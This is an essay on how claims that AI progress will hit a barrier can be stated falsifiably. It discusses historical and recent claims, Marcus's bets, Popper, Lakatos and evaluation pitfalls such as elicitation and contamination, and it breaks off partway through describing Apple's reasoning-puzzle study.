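# How to state claimed barriers to AI progress so that they can be falsified

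## What people mean by a barrier to AI progress

Since the 1950s, researchers and philosophers have named things they expected to stop or slow artificial intelligence (AI). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that significant progress in two of the four areas of intelligent activity "must await computers of an entirely different sort". In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone at it (quoted in the computer scientist Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). In January 2026 the AI researcher Yann LeCun told an audience at Davos that training large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, would never produce human-level intelligence (Jeremy Kahn, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really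 is*, 2026).

A barrier claim is a statement that some named lack or limit will stop or substantially slow AI, or one approach to it. Dreyfus named three human ways of handling information that he thought programmers could not capture on a digital computer: awareness at the fringe of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerance of ambiguity. Hofstadter thought AI lacked general intelligence, the kind that would let a chess program get bored and ask to talk about poetry. LeCun thinks it lacks a "world model", which would let a system predict the results of its actions.

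The claim that machines will never do some particular thing is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing (1950) described people who grant that machines can do everything shown so far, "but you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, doing something really new and enjoying strawberries and cream. He remarked that people usually offered no support for these statements, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one purpose and useless for any other. He traced many of these limitations to small storage, noting that until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. He therefore read the complaint that machines lacked diversity of behaviour as a complaint about storage, which engineers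 could enlarge.

### Some terms from machine learning

Most recent barrier claims concern neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train one by repeatedly giving it examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers.

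A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Most LLMs use an architecture, or basic design, called the transformer, which Google researchers proposed in 2017. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the transformer made it easier to spread training over many processors, and that a model trained once on a huge body of text can then serve many purposes.

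Scaling means building the same kind of system with more computing power, more weights and more data. Google DeepMind's 2026 report *From AGI to ASI*, which Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告* summarises, credits scaling with most of the past decade's progress and describes the gains as roughly following a power law. In the simplest form of such a law, the error E falls with computing power C as E = kC^(−a), where k and a are constants. If a were 0.1, ten times the computing power would leave about 79% of the error, and another tenfold increase would leave 79% of that. The error would keep falling, but each further cut of about 21% would take ten times as much additional computing power as the one before.

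Many barrier claims refer to the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions of AGI differ, and whether a claim is true can depend on which one is used. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he means all human abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. Under the definition in his own company's report, a system only has to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. A machine that could never make a scientific discovery would not be AGI as Hassabis defines it, but it might well meet the report's standard, since the median human makes no scientific discoveries either.

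### Statements that resemble barrier claims

A report of a current weakness becomes a barrier claim only when somebody adds that the weakness will last or that it will hold up something else. For example, the historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, made six versions of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a car hidden behind one of three doors, by changing a word or two. Switching doors brings no advantage in any of them, but ChatGPT advised switching in all six, which is evidence about one model at one time.

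That addition is easy to miss. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects published arguments of this kind, many of them from a 2018 paper by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. One of Marcus's section headings is "Deep learning thus far is data hungry". The list turns this description of deep learning so far into a prediction that reaching human level with current methods will take more data than anyone can generate or acquire. AI Impacts acknowledges that it included works whether or not their authors drew the pessimistic conclusion.

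Dated forecasts are a different kind of claim, because they give a time and need not name an obstacle. Dreyfus records that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast expired in 1967, but no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. We cannot tell from the thirty-year delay alone what the obstacle was. Optimists still make such forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Anyone can check that forecast once the year is up, provided people agree on what "replace" means.

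A definition of intelligence can also be mistaken for a prediction. Turing quotes the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who in 1949 refused to equate machine and brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Even an excellent sonnet would not be enough for Jefferson, because his condition is about what should count as intelligence and doesn't predict what machines will be able to do. AI Impacts deliberately left such arguments out of its list, reasoning that systems with human-level output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

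An impossibility proof supports a claimed barrier to AI progress only if someone also shows that the limit applies to a task people care about. In the best-known case, which Turing discussed, any given computing machine will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them, however much time it has. He replied that nobody had proved human minds free of such limits, and that another machine may be able to answer a question that defeats the first. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) reaches a similar verdict on an argument against AI based on the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The theorems still permit a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so they barely constrain the future of AI.

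### Where barrier claims sit among predictions

Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, because anyone who accepts it should expect different events from someone who rejects it. They sort predictions into four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for milestones, such as a machine passing Turing's conversation test by 2000.
- Scenarios are conditional: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
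- Plans state that a given method will work, for instance that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI.
- Issues and metastatements cover problems with some or all approaches to AI, impossibility results, and statements about the field as a whole.

Barrier claims belong under issues and metastatements. One of the paper's examples is a barrier claim, the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. The category also includes predictions about what AI will do once it exists, such as the argument that advanced AIs will tend to behave in certain dangerous ways.

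When people claim that one particular approach faces a barrier, they are usually denying that somebody's plan will work. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports LeCun as saying that the industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, an assumption he rejects. The same evidence bears on the plan and the barrier claim, so it seems fair to require the same precision of both.

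### Scope and strength

The scope of a barrier claim is the range of systems it covers, which may be one model, one architecture, all of deep learning or any computer. A claim with a wider scope is easier to refute, because more systems could be counterexamples, and it matters more if true. When a new model solves Haigh's puzzles, his finding about the older ChatGPT remains correct, but the new model's success would count as evidence against the same claim about all computers.

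Small words can change a claim's scope. In May 2025, in an interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. His statement at Davos eight months later covered any training of LLMs, not only scaling. If a company reached human level with an LLM to which it had added long-term memory and a new way of learning from experience, that would be strong evidence against the Davos statement but not the 2025 one, because the company did more than scale. In its report, Google DeepMind agrees with the narrower version, doubting that scaling the present recipe alone will suffice for AGI.

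The strongest barrier claims contain the word "never". In a 1998 article summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord thought it fairly clear that computers would never beat human storytellers, even in a contest for very short stories. A single machine victory would refute this claim, but no number of human victories could prove it, because a machine might still win a later contest.

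A weaker form is "not without a new idea". Hassabis took this position at Davos, saying that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs and listing continual learning and better long-term memory among the things he thinks are missing. It is hard to agree on what counts as new. AI Impacts defines current methods as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", but two reasonable people could disagree about whether the same memory system involves such an idea.

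The third strength is "not soon". At Brown in April 2026, LeCun said that within five years people might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. So he claims "never" about LLMs and "not soon" about AI in general, and evidence against one claim may not count against the other.

| Claim | Scope | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965: some human ways of handling information resist programming | Digital computers | Not without a new kind of computer |
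| Hofstadter, 1979: a pure chess program will not beat everyone | Programs that only play chess | Never |
| Bringsjord, 1998: machines will not out-write human storytellers | Any computer | Never |
| AI Impacts, drawing on Marcus: human level would take more data than anyone can get | Current methods, chiefly deep learning | Not without a new idea |
| LeCun, January 2026: training LLMs will not yield human-level intelligence | One type of model | Never |
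| LeCun, April 2026: human-level intelligence is more than five years off | Any approach | Not soon |

Some statements are weaker than all of these. Google DeepMind's report lists six bottlenecks, including a shortage of good text, the cost of chips and energy, and deliberate slowdowns through regulation, but says only that they might slow or stop progress beyond AGI. No outcome would contradict that, or a sceptic's claim that deep learning "may" hit a wall.

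### What becomes of a claim

Operationalizing a barrier claim means turning it into a test with a stated task, measure and passing score. A moved claim is one that its holder restates with a different or harder test after a machine passes the first. A retired claim is one that its holders, or the field, have stopped making. Sometimes they announce it. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that a year earlier he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best chess players. More often, people stop making a claim without saying so. Turing's list of alleged disabilities included the inability to make mistakes, and few chatbot users would claim that now.

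Other claims have not been refuted. LeCun repeated in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough will not come from LLMs, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. He granted that they excel at programming and mathematics. His evidence was that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere without human help, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

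### Chess and the AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligence once machines do it. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck's observation that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, a chorus of critics replied that it was not thinking. Turing had half expected this, writing that people who are told how a machine does something will find the method "really rather base".

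Chess is the usual example. Chess programs were poor when Dreyfus surveyed the field, and in 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten the one that Simon and two colleagues wrote. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though Kasparov won the match. A New York Times article, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quotes Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He now placed the barrier at music and literature. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997.

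Sceptics accused of shifting their ground reply that people had been mistaken about chess, which turned out not to need intelligence. This reply has considerable merit. Davis, writing between the two matches, pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" and could not learn or form abstractions. He considered Hofstadter's forecast thoroughly disproved but agreed with Hofstadter's deeper point about the value of being able to step outside a game and think about it. Haigh adds that the techniques used to master chess had little relevance to other tasks. If winning had required general intelligence, Deep Blue should have been able to do more than play chess.

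McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to deserve much credit for intelligence, but he rejected the popular argument that it merely searched "blindly" through positions. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as the operations of single neurons presumably are not. He and Hofstadter both compared computer chess to flight but drew opposite conclusions. Hofstadter said that a machine can bypass deep thought in chess the way one can fly without flapping wings, while McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies.

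The sceptic's reply concedes, however, that Hofstadter had been wrong about which abilities a task requires. His new line at music and literature rested on the same kind of judgement, so it needed better support than the old one. Simon also conceded a point when he told the newspaper that he had not expected brute force, more than selective search, to bring computers level with the best players. Whether someone moved a claim fairly depends on what they had committed to beforehand.

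In the same 1996 article, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go at the highest level. Krašovec documents critics who then denied that AlphaGo was intelligent because it has no sentience. He attributes their denial to people experiencing their own intelligence as self-awareness and so struggling to separate the two. That may be why the critics object, but it does not show whether they are right. Their objection is a definition of intelligence, like Jefferson's, so no improvement in play could refute it.

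## The parts a barrier claim needs before it can be tested

Evidence can count against a barrier claim only if its holder has named an outcome that would contradict it. In full, that takes eight parts:

*No system of class S will reach score θ on measure m for task T, given resources R and elicitation E, before date D, as judged by J.*

S is the claim's scope, such as all LLMs. T is the task, m is the scoring method, and θ is the passing score. R covers the money, computing power, number of attempts and human help that a system may use. E is elicitation, the effort people make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, memory or extra training. D is the deadline, and J is whoever judges the result.

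Suppose a critic believes that machines cannot translate poetry. With all eight parts, the claim might be that before the end of 2028, no LLM will translate fifty unpublished sonnets so well that a panel of five bilingual poets prefers its versions to a professional's at least half the time. The developer could use any prompts and spend up to $100 on computing per poem, but no human could edit the translations.

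The critic also needs to state separately what it would mean for AI progress if a system passed. They might accept that a machine can handle any literary text without having lived a human life, or only that sonnets are easier than they look. The first concession is far larger, and it is easier to choose between them honestly before the result is known.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

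When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, the ARC Prize organisation reported that it solved unfamiliar puzzle games by writing itself compact symbolic notes on how each game worked. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this extraordinarily vindicating, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. An enthusiast for neural networks could also claim the result, because a neural network wrote the notes. Both sides can claim it unless they agree beforehand whether a neural network that writes and manipulates symbols belongs to S.

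The wording of the task can shift forecasts by decades. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) discusses a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, who as a group gave even odds that all occupations would be fully automatable within 121 years. A random subset was asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their figure was 44 years. Those asked about all occupations had first answered questions about several particular ones, which may explain part of the gap, but the two descriptions are similar enough that a 77-year difference is alarming.

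A claim without a fixed measure and passing score can survive almost any amount of progress. In 2024, Marcus's *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* reviewed his 2022 article and marked most of its statements "still true". One was that deep learning systems frequently make stupid errors. Even if the error rate fell a hundredfold, someone could still defend the word "frequently". Another statement, that not a single radiologist had been replaced, is much better because one replaced radiologist would have refuted it.

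Resources include the number of attempts, which matters most where a computer can check the answers. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt, its chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. That proof is as correct as one found on the first attempt, but it supports a different conclusion about how dependable the system is. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had published a large batch of new mathematical results without its procedure or failure rate, so outsiders could not tell how far the success would carry over to other fields. Elicitation can make as much difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the puzzle games with one harness (the software around the model during a test) and 99% with another.

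People are poor judges of their own predictions, whichever side they are on. When volunteers assessed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for Armstrong and colleagues, the forecasts did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own scoring of them was very inaccurate. An honest judge can also be unsure. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that AIs would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs in the summer, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection she found the matter more ambiguous (Cotra 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*). The same summer, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. A journal's acceptance is public, but it can take a year or more. A mathematician can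 judge a paper's worthiness sooner, though other mathematicians may disagree.

The part people most often leave out is probably the statement of what follows from the test's result. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Yudkowsky and Marcus agreed that this had happened, but they had never agreed on what it would mean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that, over three decades, people had named this as the mathematical result that would warn of dangerously advanced AI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, instead compared it to Deep Blue's win at chess, an amazing special-purpose feat that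 did not generalise to much else.

### "Never", "some day" and deadlines

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He wanted to distinguish science from other kinds of statements, and he did not think unfalsifiable statements were meaningless. Armstrong and colleagues take the same position on predictions about AI.

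Popper also pointed out that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Bringsjord's claim about storytellers has the same form, and so does any claim that "no machine will ever do T".

"Some day a machine will do T" is the exact denial of "No machine will ever do T". One success would prove the first claim and refute the second. No run of failures can refute the first or prove the second, because the next attempt might work. So only the sceptic who says "never" risks being proved wrong.

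A deadline makes it possible to prove either side of a dispute about a barrier wrong. If two people disagree about whether a machine will do T before the end of 2028, one of them will have been proved wrong by 1 January 2029. If no machine has done T by then, the sceptic was right about that date, but this doesn't show that a machine will never do T. Years of failure do make success soon look less likely, but how much less depends on how hard people were trying.

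### Which assumption failed

In practice, refutation is messier than this because no test checks one assumption on its own. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906 and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge in 1951, so philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem. Suppose a hypothesis H predicts a result only when combined with another assumption, A. If the result does not appear, we can conclude that at least one of H and A is false, but not which one.

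Astronomers twice had to decide whether a failed prediction was due to the theory or to an assumption used with it. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, they rejected the assumption that they knew of all the planets, calculated where a missing one would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. This time the theory was wrong, and Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915.

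Hofstadter's chess forecast also rested on the assumptions that beating everyone at chess takes general intelligence and that a program built only for chess would lack it. Deep Blue showed that at least one was false, and nearly everyone, including Hofstadter, gave up the first.

Yudkowsky argues that this will probably keep happening. People are unsure how much thought a task requires and how easily it can be done without it, so the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. He concluded that Deep Blue had taught us more about chess than about progress in AI, but he read AlphaGo differently because its designers had applied fairly general techniques to Go. How a machine wins therefore helps show which assumption to drop, which is another reason to want the method published. Ordinary tests of language models have the same problem,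 since a model may fail because of poor elicitation or pass because its training data contained the test items (contamination).

### When a moved claim is fair

Someone who can always blame another assumption when a prediction fails may never have to accept that their claim is refuted. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave an invented example. A physicist sees a planet deviate from the path Newton's theory predicts and proposes that an unseen second planet is pulling on it. Telescopes don't find the second planet, so he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field has disturbed the satellite's instruments, and so on. Each proposal would have been a triumph for Newton's theory if it had been confirmed.

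Lakatos's solution, published in 1970, was to judge a whole series of revisions. A revision is progressive if it predicts something beyond the result that prompted it and some of these new predictions turn out to be true. A series is degenerating if its revisions only explain away awkward results after they appear. The Neptune hypothesis was a progressive revision. The Vulcan hypothesis also predicted something new, but the prediction failed.

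When someone revises a barrier claim, the revision is fair if it rules out some result that the old version allowed and that opponents expect, and if the person says so before the result is known. Whether the revised claim deserves belief then depends on how its new predictions turn out.

In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander describes a cycle that fits Lakatos's story fairly well. A company releases an impressive AI. A critic, usually Marcus in Alexander's telling, shows that it fails at some trivial tasks and argues that those tasks need true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does them, and the critics find slightly less trivial tasks that it fails. Alexander is describing people he disagrees with, and the failures they found were real at the time. By Lakatos's first condition, these critics do better than someone who only replies "that wasn't intelligence", since each new list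 of tasks is a new prediction. But if the predictions keep failing, as Alexander says they do, the critics aren't learning much from their idea of which tasks require intelligence.

Optimists also move their claims. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) calls this quietly pushing back the date. The two forecasts differ in wording, and the second is falsifiable. But there is no account of why the first one failed, and without that we have no reason to trust the new date more than the old one.

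### Getting a testable version out of a philosophical argument

Many of the best-known arguments against AI come from philosophers who were not trying to make predictions. Armstrong and colleagues think these arguments often contain a testable prediction anyway. To find it, they ask what would be impossible if the argument were right. If the answer is "nothing", they ask the same question about the intuition that makes the argument attractive.

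Their example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible. Any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic has a true sentence, its Gödel sentence, that it cannot prove, and Lucas thought that a human could see that such a sentence is true but a machine could not. As it stands, this argument implies no limit on the practical work a machine could do. The intuition behind it seems to be that machines have trouble with self-referential sentences, so the extracted prediction is "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs".

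The next step is to look for hidden assumptions. Lucas's argument requires that a real program on a real computer behaves like an idealised reasoner that instantly knows everything its axioms imply, but such a program may be more like a fallible human. Identifying this assumption lets two people who have been arguing about Gödel argue about whether real programs behave this way.

The same method weakens Bruce Edmonds's "no free lunch" argument. When we try to fill in the eight parts, the problem is T. The theorems concern performance across every possible circumstance, including endless ones that no person will ever meet, so they put almost no limit on performance at the tasks people care about.

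Extraction usually produces a claim that forbids less than the original seemed to and is more likely to be true. That makes the method easy to abuse, and Armstrong and colleagues warn against using it to weaken an argument one dislikes or strengthen one that one favours. They cite Schopenhauer's satirical advice on winning disputes, which was to stretch an opponent's claim as wide as possible and keep one's own narrow. The aim should be to find the most reasonable falsifiable version of the claim and judge later whether it is true.

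The original author may reject a prediction extracted from their argument. If so, its failure counts against the intuition behind the prediction but may not count against the argument itself. The extracted prediction also still needs a measure, a passing score and a date. "Self-reference will be a problem" has none of these, and a determined defender could find some problem with self-reference in any system.

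### Marcus's two lists

In 2022 Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He complained that the term AGI was vague and proposed to operationalize it with five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
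- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Other people raised the stake to $500,000 within a week, but Musk had not replied.

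At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they kept the film, novel, code and proof tasks, dropped the cooking task because they wanted nothing physical, and added six. Three of these require an AI to write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up, learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases. The other three require it to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

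| Part | 2022 list | 2024 bet |
|---|---|---|
| Systems (S) | Any AI; since a 2024 clarification, a single system | Any AI, but not ten completely separate systems |
| Tasks (T) and measures (m) | Five tasks, measured in words | Ten tasks, mostly measured in words |
| Passing score (θ) | Three of five | Eight of ten |
| Resources (R) | Not stated | About $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task |
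| Elicitation (E) | Not stated | Some tailoring to each task |
| Date (D) | "In 2029" | End of 2027 |
| Judge (J) | Not stated | A panel that both men accept, with broad discretion |
| What follows | With fewer than three, AI is not yet general | Eight would be strong evidence that AI is general |

The 2022 list was an opening offer, and Marcus invited takers to agree the ground rules with him, so its gaps are forgivable, but they would still have caused trouble. "In 2029" could mean the first day of the year or the last. In June 2024 he added that a single system must do the three tasks, because three separate systems would obviously not count as general. That is very likely what he had meant, but it makes the bet harder for a taker to win, and Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a prediction by its original wording, not by its author's later clarifications.

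Brundage gave odds of ten to one. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. In an ordinary wager, those odds would make sense only for someone who put his chance of winning above about 91%. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* disagreed, and in January 2025 gave Marcus an 83% chance. Yet forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030. So the choice of tasks, passing score and date was enough to make Marcus the favourite instead of the likely loser.

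Some of the bet's terms are exact. After Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage changed it to a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, which a system passes only if it gets all 20 right. This is a strict standard, because a system that converts 95% of papers correctly, with independent errors, would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that someone can trace back to those libraries with at most N extra pages of reading, but Marcus and Brundage left N to be announced.

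Other terms are open to dispute. Nobody can show that 10,000 lines of code contain no bugs, only that testers have not found any. "Reliably" could mean nine times in ten or 999 in 1,000. The measures for the books, screenplays and discoveries are the vaguest, and Brundage cannot win without at least one of those three tasks, because an AI that did the other seven perfectly would be one short. One reader commented under the announcement that not many people can do these things either, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

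That comment points to a gap in the last row of the table. Marcus and Brundage agreed on what to conclude from eight successes, but not from seven. If AI does everything on the list except win the equivalent of a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel, Marcus wins the bet, but hardly anyone should take that as evidence of a barrier to human-level AI.

On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". The next day he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. These statements don't establish who is ahead, because under the bet's terms a task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has tried it. Somebody would have to run the tests. The best models of late 2026 can very likely answer most questions about a new novel, but the judges would have to decide whether they do it "reliably".

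The Riemann proof has since given an early indication of how the judging might go. Marcus did not mention the bet when he wrote about the proof on 22 November, but he insisted that current AI could not have found it alone and that Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, supports both sides. He writes that he steered the work to the right starting point and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The judges would have to decide whether that counts as little human involvement, and whether a proof in pure mathematics can be a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery when there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude also put their argument into computer-checkable form, which is encouraging for the proof task, but that task requires converting 20 papers by other people.

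### Yudkowsky's question

A few years before either list, Yudkowsky attended a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which a recent system had scored between 50% and 60%. This panellist was quite confident that no technique would reach 80% or 90% within two years.

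The second answer is the better barrier claim, because it specifies a task, a measure, a passing score (give or take ten points), a deadline and the widest possible class of systems. Within months there was a breakthrough, and a colleague of Yudkowsky's found a paper reporting scores of up to 70%. The forecast still held, as OpenAI's GPT-2 scored only about 71% in February 2019. Another language model passed 90% later that year. Two years after the answers were given, no robot was dependably putting away dishes in ordinary kitchens.

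Both panellists were right, but Yudkowsky was more interested in the silence. He argued that anyone who knows enough to say what will be impossible in ten years should also be able to make much weaker claims about what will be impossible in two. He concluded that most confident claims that AGI is far away did not come from any model of progress.

The first half of this is sound. Anyone who believes that no machine will do T within ten years must also believe that no machine will do it within two. But the panel could have met that demand by answering "AGI". Yudkowsky had asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, which requires knowing the limit of what is possible, and people can be sure that something is far beyond that limit without knowing where it is. I can be confident that nobody will run a mile in two minutes this decade without knowing whether the record will fall by a second.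 The panellists may also have feared embarrassment. Demis Hassabis was in the room, and Yudkowsky joked that they all knew Hassabis would have DeepMind do whatever they named.

The question is still worth asking anyone who claims a barrier, because it makes them choose a task and a date. It doesn't make them specify the other parts, though. The dishwasher answer leaves out how many loads the robot must manage, in whose kitchen, and how long it may take. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* later included a similar robot among its tasks and settled some of these details. The robot had to wash the dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time.

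## What a failed test and a passed test can show

A test can have all eight parts in order and still mislead, because performance doesn't always reflect competence. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is what a person or system does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, and the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf illustrate it with two students in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). One student knows the material but fails an exam out of anxiety, and the other doesn't know it but passes by cheating.

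In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Machines that do well on average still fail in strange ways, and he asked how we can tell whether such a failure comes from a deep difference in ability or from something superficial.

A model can fail a test for a superficial reason, such as the format of the answer. In a false-belief test, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the model must say where the owner will look for it. A base model, meaning an LLM trained only to predict text, may be unable to answer in the required form. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same model may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible endings of the story.

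The comparison with people can also be unfair. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what humans can do. He thinks AI researchers have examined the machines' scores sceptically but paid very little attention to the human scores used for comparison.

### How much a result should count

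A common rule is that success under fair conditions shows that the ability exists, while failure shows only that it did not appear in this attempt. The rule is sound, but it depends heavily on what counts as fair, and some failures are far more informative than others.

Likelihood ratios make this more precise. For a pass, we divide the chance that a system with the ability would pass by the chance that a system without it would. For a failure, we divide the chance that a system without the ability would fail by the chance that a system with it would. The percentages in this table are invented.

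| Test | Chance of passing with the ability | Chance of passing without it | A pass favours the ability by | A failure favours its absence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty prompts, new questions | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Careful elicitation, new questions | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Careful elicitation, leaked questions | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

With hasty prompts, a pass is much stronger evidence than a failure, as the rule suggests. With careful elicitation, the two are equally strong evidence. If the questions have leaked into the training data, the rule is reversed, because a pass then means little, while a system that fails even with that advantage probably lacks the ability.

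The number of attempts affects how much a failed test can show. A model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 11%, because a model with that rate would fail 25 times in a row about 5% of the time. An 11% success rate is enough to solve a task when a computer can check many attempts.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published the best-known recent attempt to get from failed tests to a barrier. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used puzzles because they suspected that the usual mathematics benchmarks were contaminated, and because they could make a puzzle harder one piece at a time:

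- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
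- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

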